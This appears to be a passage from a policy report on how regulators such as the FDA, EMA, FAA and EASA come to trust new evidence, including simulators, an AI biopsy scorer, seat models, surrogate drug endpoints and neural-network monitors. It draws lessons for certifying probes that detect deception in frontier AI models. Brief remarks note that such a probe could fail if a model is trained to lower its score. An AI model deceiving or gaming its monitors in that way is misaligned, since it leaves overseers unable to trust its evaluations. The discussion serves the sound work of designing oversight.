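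The 2023 guidance covers models built on physical or biological principles, not machine learning. In January 2025, the FDA proposed using the same two-part risk rating for AI models that support drug applications. The rating would also work for evidence about frontier models, but the decision consequence is always high if a model's failure could kill many people. A regulator could then justify accepting weaker proof for a probe only by reducing the probe's influence on the decision, for example by requiring other evidence that would catch its mistakes.

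### The diabetes simulator

The FDA accepted one important computer model ten years before V&V 40 appeared. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need it from outside the body. An *artificial pancreas* connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and uses an algorithm to choose the dose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test their algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

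Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova built a simulator to replace the animals. It calculates how the glucose in a person's blood changes from moment to moment:

change in blood glucose = absorption from food + production by the liver − use by the brain and other organs that don't need insulin − loss in urine − net flow into tissues where insulin acts

Further equations describe how insulin spreads from the pump and affects the liver and tissues. Each virtual patient has a different set of values for the model's parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin. The original simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The researchers built the underlying model from detailed measurements of how 204 people without diabetes responded to a meal. They then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and compared it with data from patients.

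In each cycle of a test, the simulator produces a glucose reading with realistic sensor errors, the algorithm chooses a dose, a simulated pump delivers it, and the equations give the next glucose level. A developer can quickly put hundreds of virtual patients through a day of meals, including some who are unusually sensitive to insulin. Animal tests would be slow and expensive, and animals process glucose differently from people.

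In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control algorithms. Three months later, relying only on simulator tests, it allowed researchers to begin a human trial of an algorithm.

The FDA did not accept the simulator as a substitute for human trials. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system that automatically adjusted background insulin, won approval in 2016 after a three-month study of 124 people. The simulator's developers said that an algorithm that fails on the virtual patients will probably fail on real ones, but that success in the simulator doesn't guarantee success in people. So the simulator is mainly useful for rejecting bad algorithms early.

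The simulator was fairly safe to accept because it replaced a weak form of evidence, and the next step was a small trial with doctors close by who could act if it had missed something. The 2008 version did not model glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too low. The developers added it in a new version, which the FDA accepted in 2013, and later work added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. The FDA didn't wait for a complete model of human metabolism, which would have taken much longer and probably wasn't necessary for this use.

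### AIM-NASH

AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies, is a closer precedent for AI regulators because nobody can derive its accuracy from known biology. The US company PathAI developed it and now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified it in February 2025. The FDA (2025) followed in December, making it the first AI tool to qualify in the FDA's drug program.

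AIM-NASH is software that proposes scores for liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. Pathologists grade a biopsy for fat (steatosis), inflammation, swollen cells (ballooning) and scarring (fibrosis). They often disagree, so trials commonly use a panel in which two experts score each biopsy and a third settles disagreements. With AIM-NASH, a single pathologist reviews the software's scores.

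The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the main study, which used 1,501 biopsy cases from three drug trials. PathAI compared pathologists who used the tool, and others who worked without it, with the scores of an expert panel. It measured agreement by *weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − (average difference in grades) / (average difference expected by chance)

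A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the tool to pass, the kappa for pathologists using it could be at most 0.1 below that of pathologists working without it, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
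| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The tool passed on all four features and clearly improved agreement on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists differ most. When laboratories at three sites scanned the same slides, AIM-NASH gave the same grade 85 to 91% of the time, depending on the feature, while pairs of pathologists agreed 45 to 70% of the time. That consistency is valuable in a trial, though a tool can also make the same mistake every time.

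The EMA pointed out that individual pathologists were not the most relevant comparison, since one pathologist with the tool would replace a whole panel. PathAI then ran an extra, exploratory analysis comparing the tool with the combined scores of several pathologists. AIM-NASH did slightly worse but stayed within the margin of 0.1. PathAI (2025) advertises the tool as being "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", which is a generous reading of that result.

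Both agencies made it a condition that a pathologist look at the whole slide and accept or reject each score. In the study, this review did little to improve accuracy, as the nearly identical last two columns of the table show. The study's procedure for rejecting a score applied when the pathologist disagreed by two grades or more, which happened in fewer than 2% of cases, while disagreements of one grade occurred in 15 to 22%. Human review may still catch a damaged slide or an unexpected disease, but the study gives little reason to rely on it to correct ordinary scoring errors. An AI regulator that requires a person to check a probe's results should ask how often the person changes them and whether the changes help.

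The EMA also accepted some failures. AIM-NASH can color the areas of a slide where it detects each feature, to help the pathologist check its scores. PathAI had to show that these overlays succeeded in at least 85% of image sections, even at the lower end of the uncertainty range. For ballooning, the success rate was 87%, but the lower end of the range was 83%. The EMA concluded that the study had formally failed, but that this mattered little because a pathologist would also read the slide. The three experts who judged the overlays also disagreed with each other, finding ballooning in 44%, 58% and 69% of the same sections.

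The tool may also lead trials to enrol more patients who don't qualify. MASH trials mostly recruit patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. Compared with pathologists working without the tool, those using it were 9.3 percentage points better at recognizing these patients but 8.6 points worse at excluding everyone else.

PathAI also used the software to rescore finished drug trials, without a pathologist's review. In one trial, the new scores showed a statistically significant benefit of the drug pegbelfermin that the original scores had not. In another, they made the effect of lower doses of semaglutide look smaller. The EMA found this reassuring because the changes went in both directions. That is some evidence against a bias toward positive results, but it doesn't show which set of scores was right.

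### What the agencies did not accept

Neither agency accepted AIM-NASH as a replacement for the pathologist, and PathAI says it is not for diagnosing patients outside trials. The EMA limited it to slides from one model of scanner and did not accept it for judging progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA's qualification covers enrolment and the biopsy results that support accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach patients before its full benefit is known.

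In the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, PathAI had originally proposed a more ambitious use for the scores, as a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement that stands in for how patients fare. The validation studies tested whether the tool agrees with experts about a biopsy, not whether a better score means that a patient will live longer.

The process was slow, and many AI models are released and replaced in the time it took. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020 and submitted its letter of intent that April, but the FDA didn't qualify the tool until more than five and a half years later. The EMA gave advice on the plan in 2021 and took about 20 months to reach a decision after PathAI's final submission in June 2023.

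The EMA's opinion applies only to the version of AIM-NASH that PathAI tested, which the company has "locked" against further training. The agency encourages improvements but has no procedure for approving changes to a qualified tool. Any drug company that uses a later version must document all the changes in its own application, and major changes may require a new qualification. This brings back some of the case-by-case review that qualification was meant to avoid. The EMA also warned that machine learning tools can become less accurate as slides, scanners and procedures change, and that regulators have no settled method for dealing with this. A deception probe would be even harder to keep qualified, because it reads the internal activity of a specific model, and further training can change that activity even if the probe stays the same.

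## How can a regulator come to rely on a method in stages?

A regulator does not have to choose between rejecting a new method and trusting it completely. In *staged acceptance*, it gives the method more weight step by step as experience with it grows. Four degrees of reliance differ in what the method may replace:

| Degree of reliance | What the method may replace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use without credit | Nothing | Optional safety equipment in small airplanes |
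| Credit within a tested range | New tests of a product that closely resembles one already tested | Computer models of aircraft seats |
| Provisional credit | Proof that the regulator still expects to receive later | Drugs approved on an early measurement |
| Full replacement | The older method, for a stated purpose | Mathematical proof instead of unit tests at Airbus |

Full replacement is narrower than it sounds, since the diabetes simulator replaced animal trials but not human ones. The examples also involve different methods, none of which went through all four degrees, so they are better evidence of how each degree works than of how a method moves from one degree to the next.

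### Use without credit

Approval procedures for small airplanes used to discourage optional equipment such as carbon monoxide detectors. The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) created a simpler approval process for small airplanes and helicopters. It covers equipment such as smoke detectors, traffic warnings and extra attitude indicators, which show whether the aircraft is level.

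The manufacturer proposes an industry standard, which the FAA can accept, accept in part or add to. The manufacturer then certifies that its equipment meets the standard. The safety evaluation is based on how bad the result would be if the equipment failed, however unlikely that is. If the result could be worse than minor, the ordinary certification rules apply.

The equipment's documents must include the sentence "No operational credit may be taken", or similar wording. An optional attitude indicator, for example, may not replace the one that the rules require. The FAA can therefore approve the equipment without knowing exactly how reliable it is.

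This works only if people treat the equipment as an extra. A pilot may come to prefer the optional display because it is newer and easier to read. Under the policy, manufacturers therefore consider misleading information as well as outright failure, and the FAA may require a warning label in the cockpit. Officials could likewise come to rely on a deception probe. If its readings are always reassuring, they may examine the other evidence less carefully, even though the probe officially has no bearing on their decision.

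The FAA's policy also has weak provisions for learning from experience. Manufacturers must report failures, but the policy only recommends a database of units shipped and users' feedback, "when practical". A regulator that wants to rely more on a method later needs to know how often the method was right, which failure reports alone cannot show.

### Credit within a tested range

Many aircraft seats have to pass a sled test with a dummy strapped in. When the FAA proposed this requirement for small airplanes in 1986, it said there was not enough data for computer models to replace the test, but it worded the rule so that they could later. The first guidance on such models came in May 2003, after a consortium of companies, universities and government bodies had developed a method.

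The FAA's current guidance is Advisory Circular 20-146A, *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), last revised in November 2024. It allows manufacturers to use a model in two ways. They can use it to find the worst case, such as the seat position that puts the most load on a leg, and then test that case physically. They can also use a model instead of a test, but only for a modified version of a seat that has already passed.

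The manufacturer must compare the model with sled tests of that original seat, called the baseline, and the FAA will not accept a model validated against another validated model. Without this rule, a company could model a slightly different seat, use the result to validate a model of the next one, and after several steps end up with a seat that no longer resembled any it had tested.

The model and the test must agree on whatever matters for the intended use. Unless the manufacturer and the FAA agree on other figures beforehand, peak loads must match within 10%. The head injury criterion, a score based on how violently the dummy's head decelerates, has a legal limit of 1,000 and must match within 100 units. The circular distinguishes validation from *calibration*, in which engineers adjust a model until it fits the test. A calibrated model may fit that test very well and still fail to predict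 one that nobody has run.

Even repeated physical tests give different results, so the FAA recommends staying some way below the legal limits. For example, the load on the dummy's lower spine must not exceed 1,500 pounds. Repeated tests of seat cushions vary by about 125 pounds either way, which the FAA converts to a standard deviation of about 42 pounds. The recommended limit for a model's prediction is then

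1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. With one of the two types of dummy, the limit drops further if the model has already proved too optimistic. A model that predicted 1,350 pounds when the test gave 1,400 may be used only up to 1,380.

The circular restricts extrapolation in several ways:

- **Design:** Tests of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one.
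- **Direction:** A model validated on a forward impact cannot be used for a vertical one.
- **Attachment to the floor:** Significant changes in material, or in how the load passes into the floor, need new sled tests.
- **Head impact:** If the head would strike something at a much higher speed, the manufacturer will probably have to test again.
- **Spare strength:** The less of it a part has, the less a model may be used to justify reducing it. If a part could carry 40% more than its load in the baseline seat, the modified design must leave it able to carry at least 30% more.

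The circular also warns that comparing a model only with tests in which nothing broke gives little confidence that it can predict a break. A deception probe has the same problem if its developers have tried it only on AI models that behave honestly.

In 2012 slides on the original circular, the FAA expected the circular's use to evolve as industry and the agency "get smart" about this kind of modeling. More than sixteen years passed between the proposed rule and the first circular, and even now a new kind of seat starts with a physical test. The process is slow, but the restrictions are specific enough for an engineer to tell when a seat model is being used beyond its accepted limits. Nobody can yet write equally specific restrictions for AI models.

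### Provisional credit for drugs

Sometimes the decisive test takes so long that people would die waiting for the result. In 1992, in response to the HIV epidemic, the FDA created *accelerated approval* for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. A company can get approval by showing an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. It must then run a *confirmatory trial* to check that patients benefit.

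The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, sorts such measurements by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. Blood pressure qualifies because many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, as tumor shrinkage often has. A measurement with less evidence can support neither kind of approval.

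A regulator can accept a surrogate provisionally, then rely on it more once evidence gathered during that period supports it. For example, the FDA once gave HIV drugs accelerated approval if they suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and used results at 48 weeks to confirm the benefit. The amount of virus in the blood is now a validated surrogate, so a shorter-term effect on it can support ordinary approval.

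The potential gains are large. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. The risk is that a drug may improve the surrogate but fail to help patients, or even harm them.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

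People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that this would save lives. A pilot study of 500 patients had been too small to show whether it did.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and recruited heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether any worked. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired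 effect on the surrogate.

The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part early, after patients had spent an average of ten months in it:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. A follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early because more patients were dying on the drug.

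CAST did not establish why the drugs killed people. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would leave the damage in place. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they killed people. The drugs do more than remove extra beats, because they block the sodium channels that help carry electrical signals through the heart. Nonfatal heart problems were about equally common in both groups, and *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a later review, describes similar rates of arrhythmia and of events caused by poor blood supply, but says these were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. A plausible explanation is that the drugs left the heart less able to survive a new crisis, which a count of extra beats could not reveal.

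The surrogate predicted death fairly well until doctors began to act on it. A deception probe's score could likewise become a poor predictor of deception if a model is trained to lower it.

Negative results also have a context of use. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied. A regulator that sees a probe fail on one kind of model should be careful about rejecting probes in general.

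### Late and failed confirmation

The FDA had approved flecainide before accelerated approval existed, but CAST shows why confirmatory trials matter. Many of these trials have been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. In 2022, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those, 35 had missed an original deadline, four by five to nearly twelve years. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials.

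Finished trials have often failed to show a benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had more than five years of follow-up. In 19, the drug had not improved survival or quality of life, and in seven the results were still missing. The American Association for Cancer Research's account of the study, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, reports that 22% of the 46 uses, or about ten, had left the market, so at least nine of those 19 remained.

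One reason is that the later proof is often another surrogate measure. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on surrogates. This can be justified when a good trial of survival is impractical. For example, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which obscures its effect on survival. But some provisional approvals then become permanent without anyone having established whether the drug helps patients live longer.

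The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, passed in late 2022, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and makes companies report progress about every 180 days instead of every year. Starting the trial early matters because patients have less reason to join a trial, where they might get a placebo, once they can buy the drug. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* indicates that most new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had trials at least under way.

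The requirement is harder on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living US patients, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

Congress also set out a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA can use it if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence demonstrates that the drug has not been shown to be safe or effective, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The company gets notice and an explanation, a meeting, and a written appeal to the FDA commissioner or to an official who had no part in proposing the withdrawal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee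 if none has already considered the matter. Under the old law, the company had a right to a hearing but the procedure was otherwise undefined, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024).

### Updates approved in advance

Withdrawal deals with a method or product that turns out to be bad, but the maker of an AI product may also have a better version that it cannot use without a new review. The EMA, for example, has no procedure for approving changes to the qualified biopsy tool AIM-NASH.

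For AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA offers a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer plans to make;
2. the methods by which it will develop, test and introduce them;
3. an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if each new version finds at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The company could not use that plan to start detecting tumors.

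Under a plan, the FDA judges the test that every new version must pass instead of judging each version. This suits frequent, similar updates, but it makes a weak test more dangerous, because approving one can let through a whole series of bad versions. A regulator could use such a plan for a deception probe that needs refitting whenever its model changes. A plan for an entirely new generation of models would be much harder to write, because nobody can list the relevant changes in advance.

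### What makes withdrawal work?

Going back is easiest with optional airplane equipment. The FAA's approval lasts until the manufacturer surrenders it or the FAA terminates it, and the airplane still has every instrument that the rules require. Rejecting a computer model of a seat is also fairly easy, because the manufacturer can go back to sled tests. The sleds remain in use partly because every baseline seat needs a sled test. If a retrained version of an AI device fails the planned test, the manufacturer can keep selling the old version, but this doesn't help if the fault appears only after release.

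Drugs are harder, because patients may have no good alternative and the company loses its income. Most companies have nevertheless withdrawn voluntarily when the FDA asked. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then, so the FDA had started to act before the 2022 law. Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals:

| Drug | Use | Time from proposal to withdrawal |
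|---|---|---|
| Avastin | Breast cancer | 11 months |
| Makena | Preventing premature birth | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 7 months, under the new procedure |

Pepaxto was the quickest, but one case cannot show that the new law made the difference, especially since Avastin took less than a year without it. *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* (Conti, 2024) calls the supposedly expedited process "anything but fast". The FDA had still not finalized that guidance by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

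The evidence against Avastin was clear. The FDA had approved it for breast cancer because it seemed to delay tumor growth, and four later trials failed to confirm this or to show longer survival. The liver drug Ocaliva failed a confirmatory trial in 2024, but a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial looked favorable. The FDA refused full approval and left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug at the agency's request.

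Exondys 51, a drug for the muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how a weak decision at the start makes withdrawal harder. The surrogate was the amount of dystrophin, a protein that these patients lack. Key FDA staff thought that at least 10% of the normal level was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug produced less than 1% in trials, but the FDA approved it in 2016. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. If the FDA had required the 10% level for approval, it would not have faced taking the drug away from families who had come to depend on it.

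Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA gave it full approval for patients who could still walk, partly because families valued improvements on secondary measures. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, without using its published withdrawal procedure. Patients and parents protested, and the FDA let treatment resume for those who could walk. Following the written procedure would have given both sides a chance to present evidence before the supply stopped, though it could not have prevented the dispute.

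An AI regulator would face similar pressure if a company had already released a popular model based on a provisional method. It could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance which result would end the credit and when the company must produce it. It would also need the older tests to remain usable. Once a new method fully replaces them, laboratories may close and experts may move on, so a regulator that finds a flaw in the new method could have no working test to go back to. Having companies repeat the old test on a small sample of products would cost money, but it would preserve the expertise and might reveal the flaw sooner.

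## Can interpretability help certify neural networks in aircraft?

A *neural network* computes its output from thousands or millions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples. Manufacturers would like to use neural networks to find runways in camera images or warn pilots about other aircraft. Authorities have no settled way to approve one for a critical function, and some researchers hope interpretability could provide some of the missing evidence.

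### Why the usual method fails

Under DO-178C, engineers trace code to specifications and test whether it meets them. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that estimates, from a camera image, how far an airplane is from the runway centerline and which way it is pointing. The network has about 2,300 weights. The program that multiplies and adds them is short and easy to check, but the network's behavior depends on the weights, and nobody can say which specification the 800th weight implements. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because a single image can run nearly every line of the program.

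Testing also can't cover every image the network could receive. The network takes a gray image of only 8 by 16 pixels, but if each pixel can have 256 shades, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. The test set has 26,396. Most of these possible images look nothing like a runway, but nobody can list the ones that do.

A good test result may also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so a company that tests only by day could miss large errors at night. A version of the network trained on afternoon images had a mean squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still four to six times the error on morning, afternoon or cloudy images.

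Flight experience can't fill the gap either. For large airliners, the aim is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

### EASA's answer

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sorts systems by how much authority they have:

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
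|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives information or advice | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees the system and can override it |
| 3A | Has full authority | Monitors remotely |
| 3B | Has full authority | Nothing |

These levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure could be. A system that only gives advice can still be dangerous if pilots usually follow it.

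The paper covers Levels 1 and 2. Four of its ideas matter most here:

- **Operational design domain.** The company defines the conditions in which the learned component has to work. For a landing camera, these might include the distance to the runway, the light and the weather.
- **Learning assurance.** The company shows that its data are correct and represent those conditions, and that the trained network performs well on new inputs and stays stable when inputs vary. This replaces the part of the usual process that assumes somebody wrote the behavior down.
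- **Explainability.** The system must provide understandable information about how it produces its results. Pilots need a little of this quickly, while engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need much more detail.
- **Risk mitigation.** If the company can't open the "AI black box" far enough to meet the other objectives, it may have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

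Interpretability could contribute to learning assurance and explainability, but EASA concedes that current technology may be unable to meet some of the objectives. At first, it will therefore not accept networks trained on labeled examples for functions at software levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will accept networks trained on unlabeled data only for functions no more critical than Level D.

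Engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to each of several independent parts, because a disaster would require more than one to fail. EASA does not allow this common way around its limits for the parts of a learned component. It plans to revisit the limits once it has more experience, which is a form of staged acceptance, but the paper doesn't specify how much experience would be enough.

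The concept paper is not a rule, but EASA can refer to it in a certification review item, its equivalent of an issue paper. EASA published the first proposed rules on November 10, 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. The group that helped develop it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article for the flight training industry.

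EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. It had not appeared by September 10, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA still had to respond to comments on the first. EASA does not seem to have announced the second proposal since. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

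### The FAA's roadmap and the missing standard

The FAA has published less. Version 1 of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* dates from August 2024, and FAA-sponsored researchers were still citing that version in July 2026. The roadmap is a plan, so a manufacturer can't use it as a means of compliance. According to Paul and colleagues, it favors existing standards where they fit, and treats the algorithm a network learns from data as the counterpart of low-level specifications. But nobody can read that algorithm or check it against the higher-level specifications.

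SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 are writing a joint standard for aviation products that use machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324 (some papers call the SAE version AS6983). In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues) still described it as forthcoming. EASA expects to use industry standards to help complete its means of compliance, so until this one is published, a company has to negotiate much of its evidence case by case.

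### Looking inside a landing system

In May 2026, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford University tried to produce some of the evidence that EASA wants. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, they studied a network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach. Another program can then calculate the airplane's position from these corners and the runway's known shape. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the original image, and an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of meters.

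EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output and the system's internal picture of the situation. Engineers can monitor the input by, for example, checking whether an image falls within the operational design domain, and the output by checking whether several networks agree. The Stanford researchers worked on monitoring the internal picture.

They proposed that, at a minimum, a trustworthy network must separate *content*, such as runway edges and markings, from *style*, such as haze or the colors of a particular simulator, and base its answers mostly on content. A network that relied on style might do well on familiar images and fail on new ones. Meeting this condition is not sufficient, since a network could rely on content and still locate the edges and markings incorrectly.

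The researchers tested the condition in four steps:

1. **They built a network that is easy to inspect.** It divides the image into 256 patches and describes each by 384 numbers. A very small final stage scores the patches for each corner, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patches' positions. This stage is too simple to do much work, so most of the information about the runway must already be in the 384 numbers.
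2. **They broke the numbers into simpler parts.** An algorithm looked for 512 recurring patterns, called *atoms*, and approximated each patch as a sum of no more than eight of them. The sums captured over 90% of the variation in the numbers.
3. **They sorted the atoms.** The images came from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two providers of satellite images. The researchers measured how often each atom was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. An atom active in 4, 4, 5 and 5% of patches would get about 0.1, and one active in 10, 1, 1 and 0% would get about 1.4. They labeled the half with the lower values content and the other half style.
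4. **They measured reliance.** Each atom's score is its average strength multiplied by its effect on the final stage. The share of the total score that belongs to content atoms shows how much the network relies on content.

They did this for a network that started from a general-purpose image model, and for one trained from scratch:

| | Pretrained network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
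| Average error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Average error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Reliance on content atoms | 82% | 80% |

The 82% looks encouraging, and so do the image patches that most strongly activated a few selected content atoms. These patches showed runway markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon. Style atoms responded to things like rendering artifacts. A certification reviewer could look at such patches and object if an atom labeled "content" turned out to respond to trees.

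But the reliance score did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. Both did about equally well on the training images, but the network trained from scratch did much worse on new ones. The score should help predict this kind of difference, yet Valentin and colleagues point out that the two networks' scores were statistically indistinguishable. One possible reason is that the test images came from the same four sources as the training images, so relying on style may have reduced accuracy only a little. Training on three sources and testing on the fourth would test the score more fairly.

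The sorting method also always labels half the atoms "content", regardless of what the network has learned. The score counts how often an atom is active, so atoms that are simply common could raise it. The most direct check would be to remove individual atoms and see whether the estimated corners move. The researchers leave this for future work.

### A monitor for missing runways

The researchers also used the atoms to build a monitor that could run in flight. By default, it treats an image as unusable. When certain atoms are active, each one raises the monitor's confidence that the network has found what it needs. If confidence stays too low, the system discards the network's answer.

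The researchers tested the monitor on ordinary runway images and on images cropped so that all four corners were missing. Using 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that if you pick one image of each kind at random, there is a 96% chance that it gives the ordinary one higher confidence. About 78% of the atoms it used were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

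This is a good result on a fairly easy problem, because an image with no runway corners is unusable by design. A pilot also needs a warning when the runway is visible but the network puts its corners in the wrong place, and the study did not test the monitor on that case.

Valentin and colleagues list more work needed before their evidence is ready for certification. Somebody has to specify in advance which atoms should count as content for a given task. Researchers also have to check that the atoms cover everything important in the network, and that similar ones appear when they train it again. If all four image sources share some feature, such as clear skies, the method would mislabel as content any atoms that respond to it. The images are simulated or built from satellite pictures, and the network needs another system to find the runway and crop the image first.

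For now, an authority could conclude from this study that the network represents recognizable parts of a runway and that the monitor can reject many images without a runway, but not that the network's answers are accurate enough for landing. The evidence would therefore not count toward certification, though the monitor could run as an extra safeguard.

A company that wanted to rely on the monitor instead of another check would probably have to qualify the software that finds the atoms. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If a company relies on the output without such a check, EASA said, the rigor of qualification should match the risk.

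### An argument for a runway alignment system

In their FAA-sponsored report, Paul and colleagues, most of whom work for GE Aerospace, start from the whole aircraft. They use the Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) to argue for the safety of a hypothetical system that steers an airplane along the runway centerline after landing. A failure could be catastrophic, so they assume software Level A, which EASA would not currently accept for a neural network.

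The airplane has three cameras. Each sends its images through a filter that should block unsuitable ones, and then to a separate copy of the small network described earlier. A flight management computer compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

For intent, the company must show that its specifications and training data match the conditions in which the airplane will land. For correctness, it must test the network on data the developers have never used.

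Innocuity is harder, because it concerns the parts of a product that go beyond the specifications, and nobody can divide a network into required and unrequired parts. The researchers instead list ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a safeguard against each, either in the network's component or in the equipment that receives its results. They count a wrong answer even to a normal image as a failure condition, since no network is right every time.

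As one safeguard, the flight computer must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. If each network independently made a dangerous error in one landing out of 1,000, all three would do so together in only one landing out of a billion. But copies of the same network are unlikely to fail independently. A strange shadow or a faded centerline could lead all three to the same wrong answer, which would not trigger the warning. The researchers call their use of redundancy a simple notional example, so this is a weakness of the example more than of the method.

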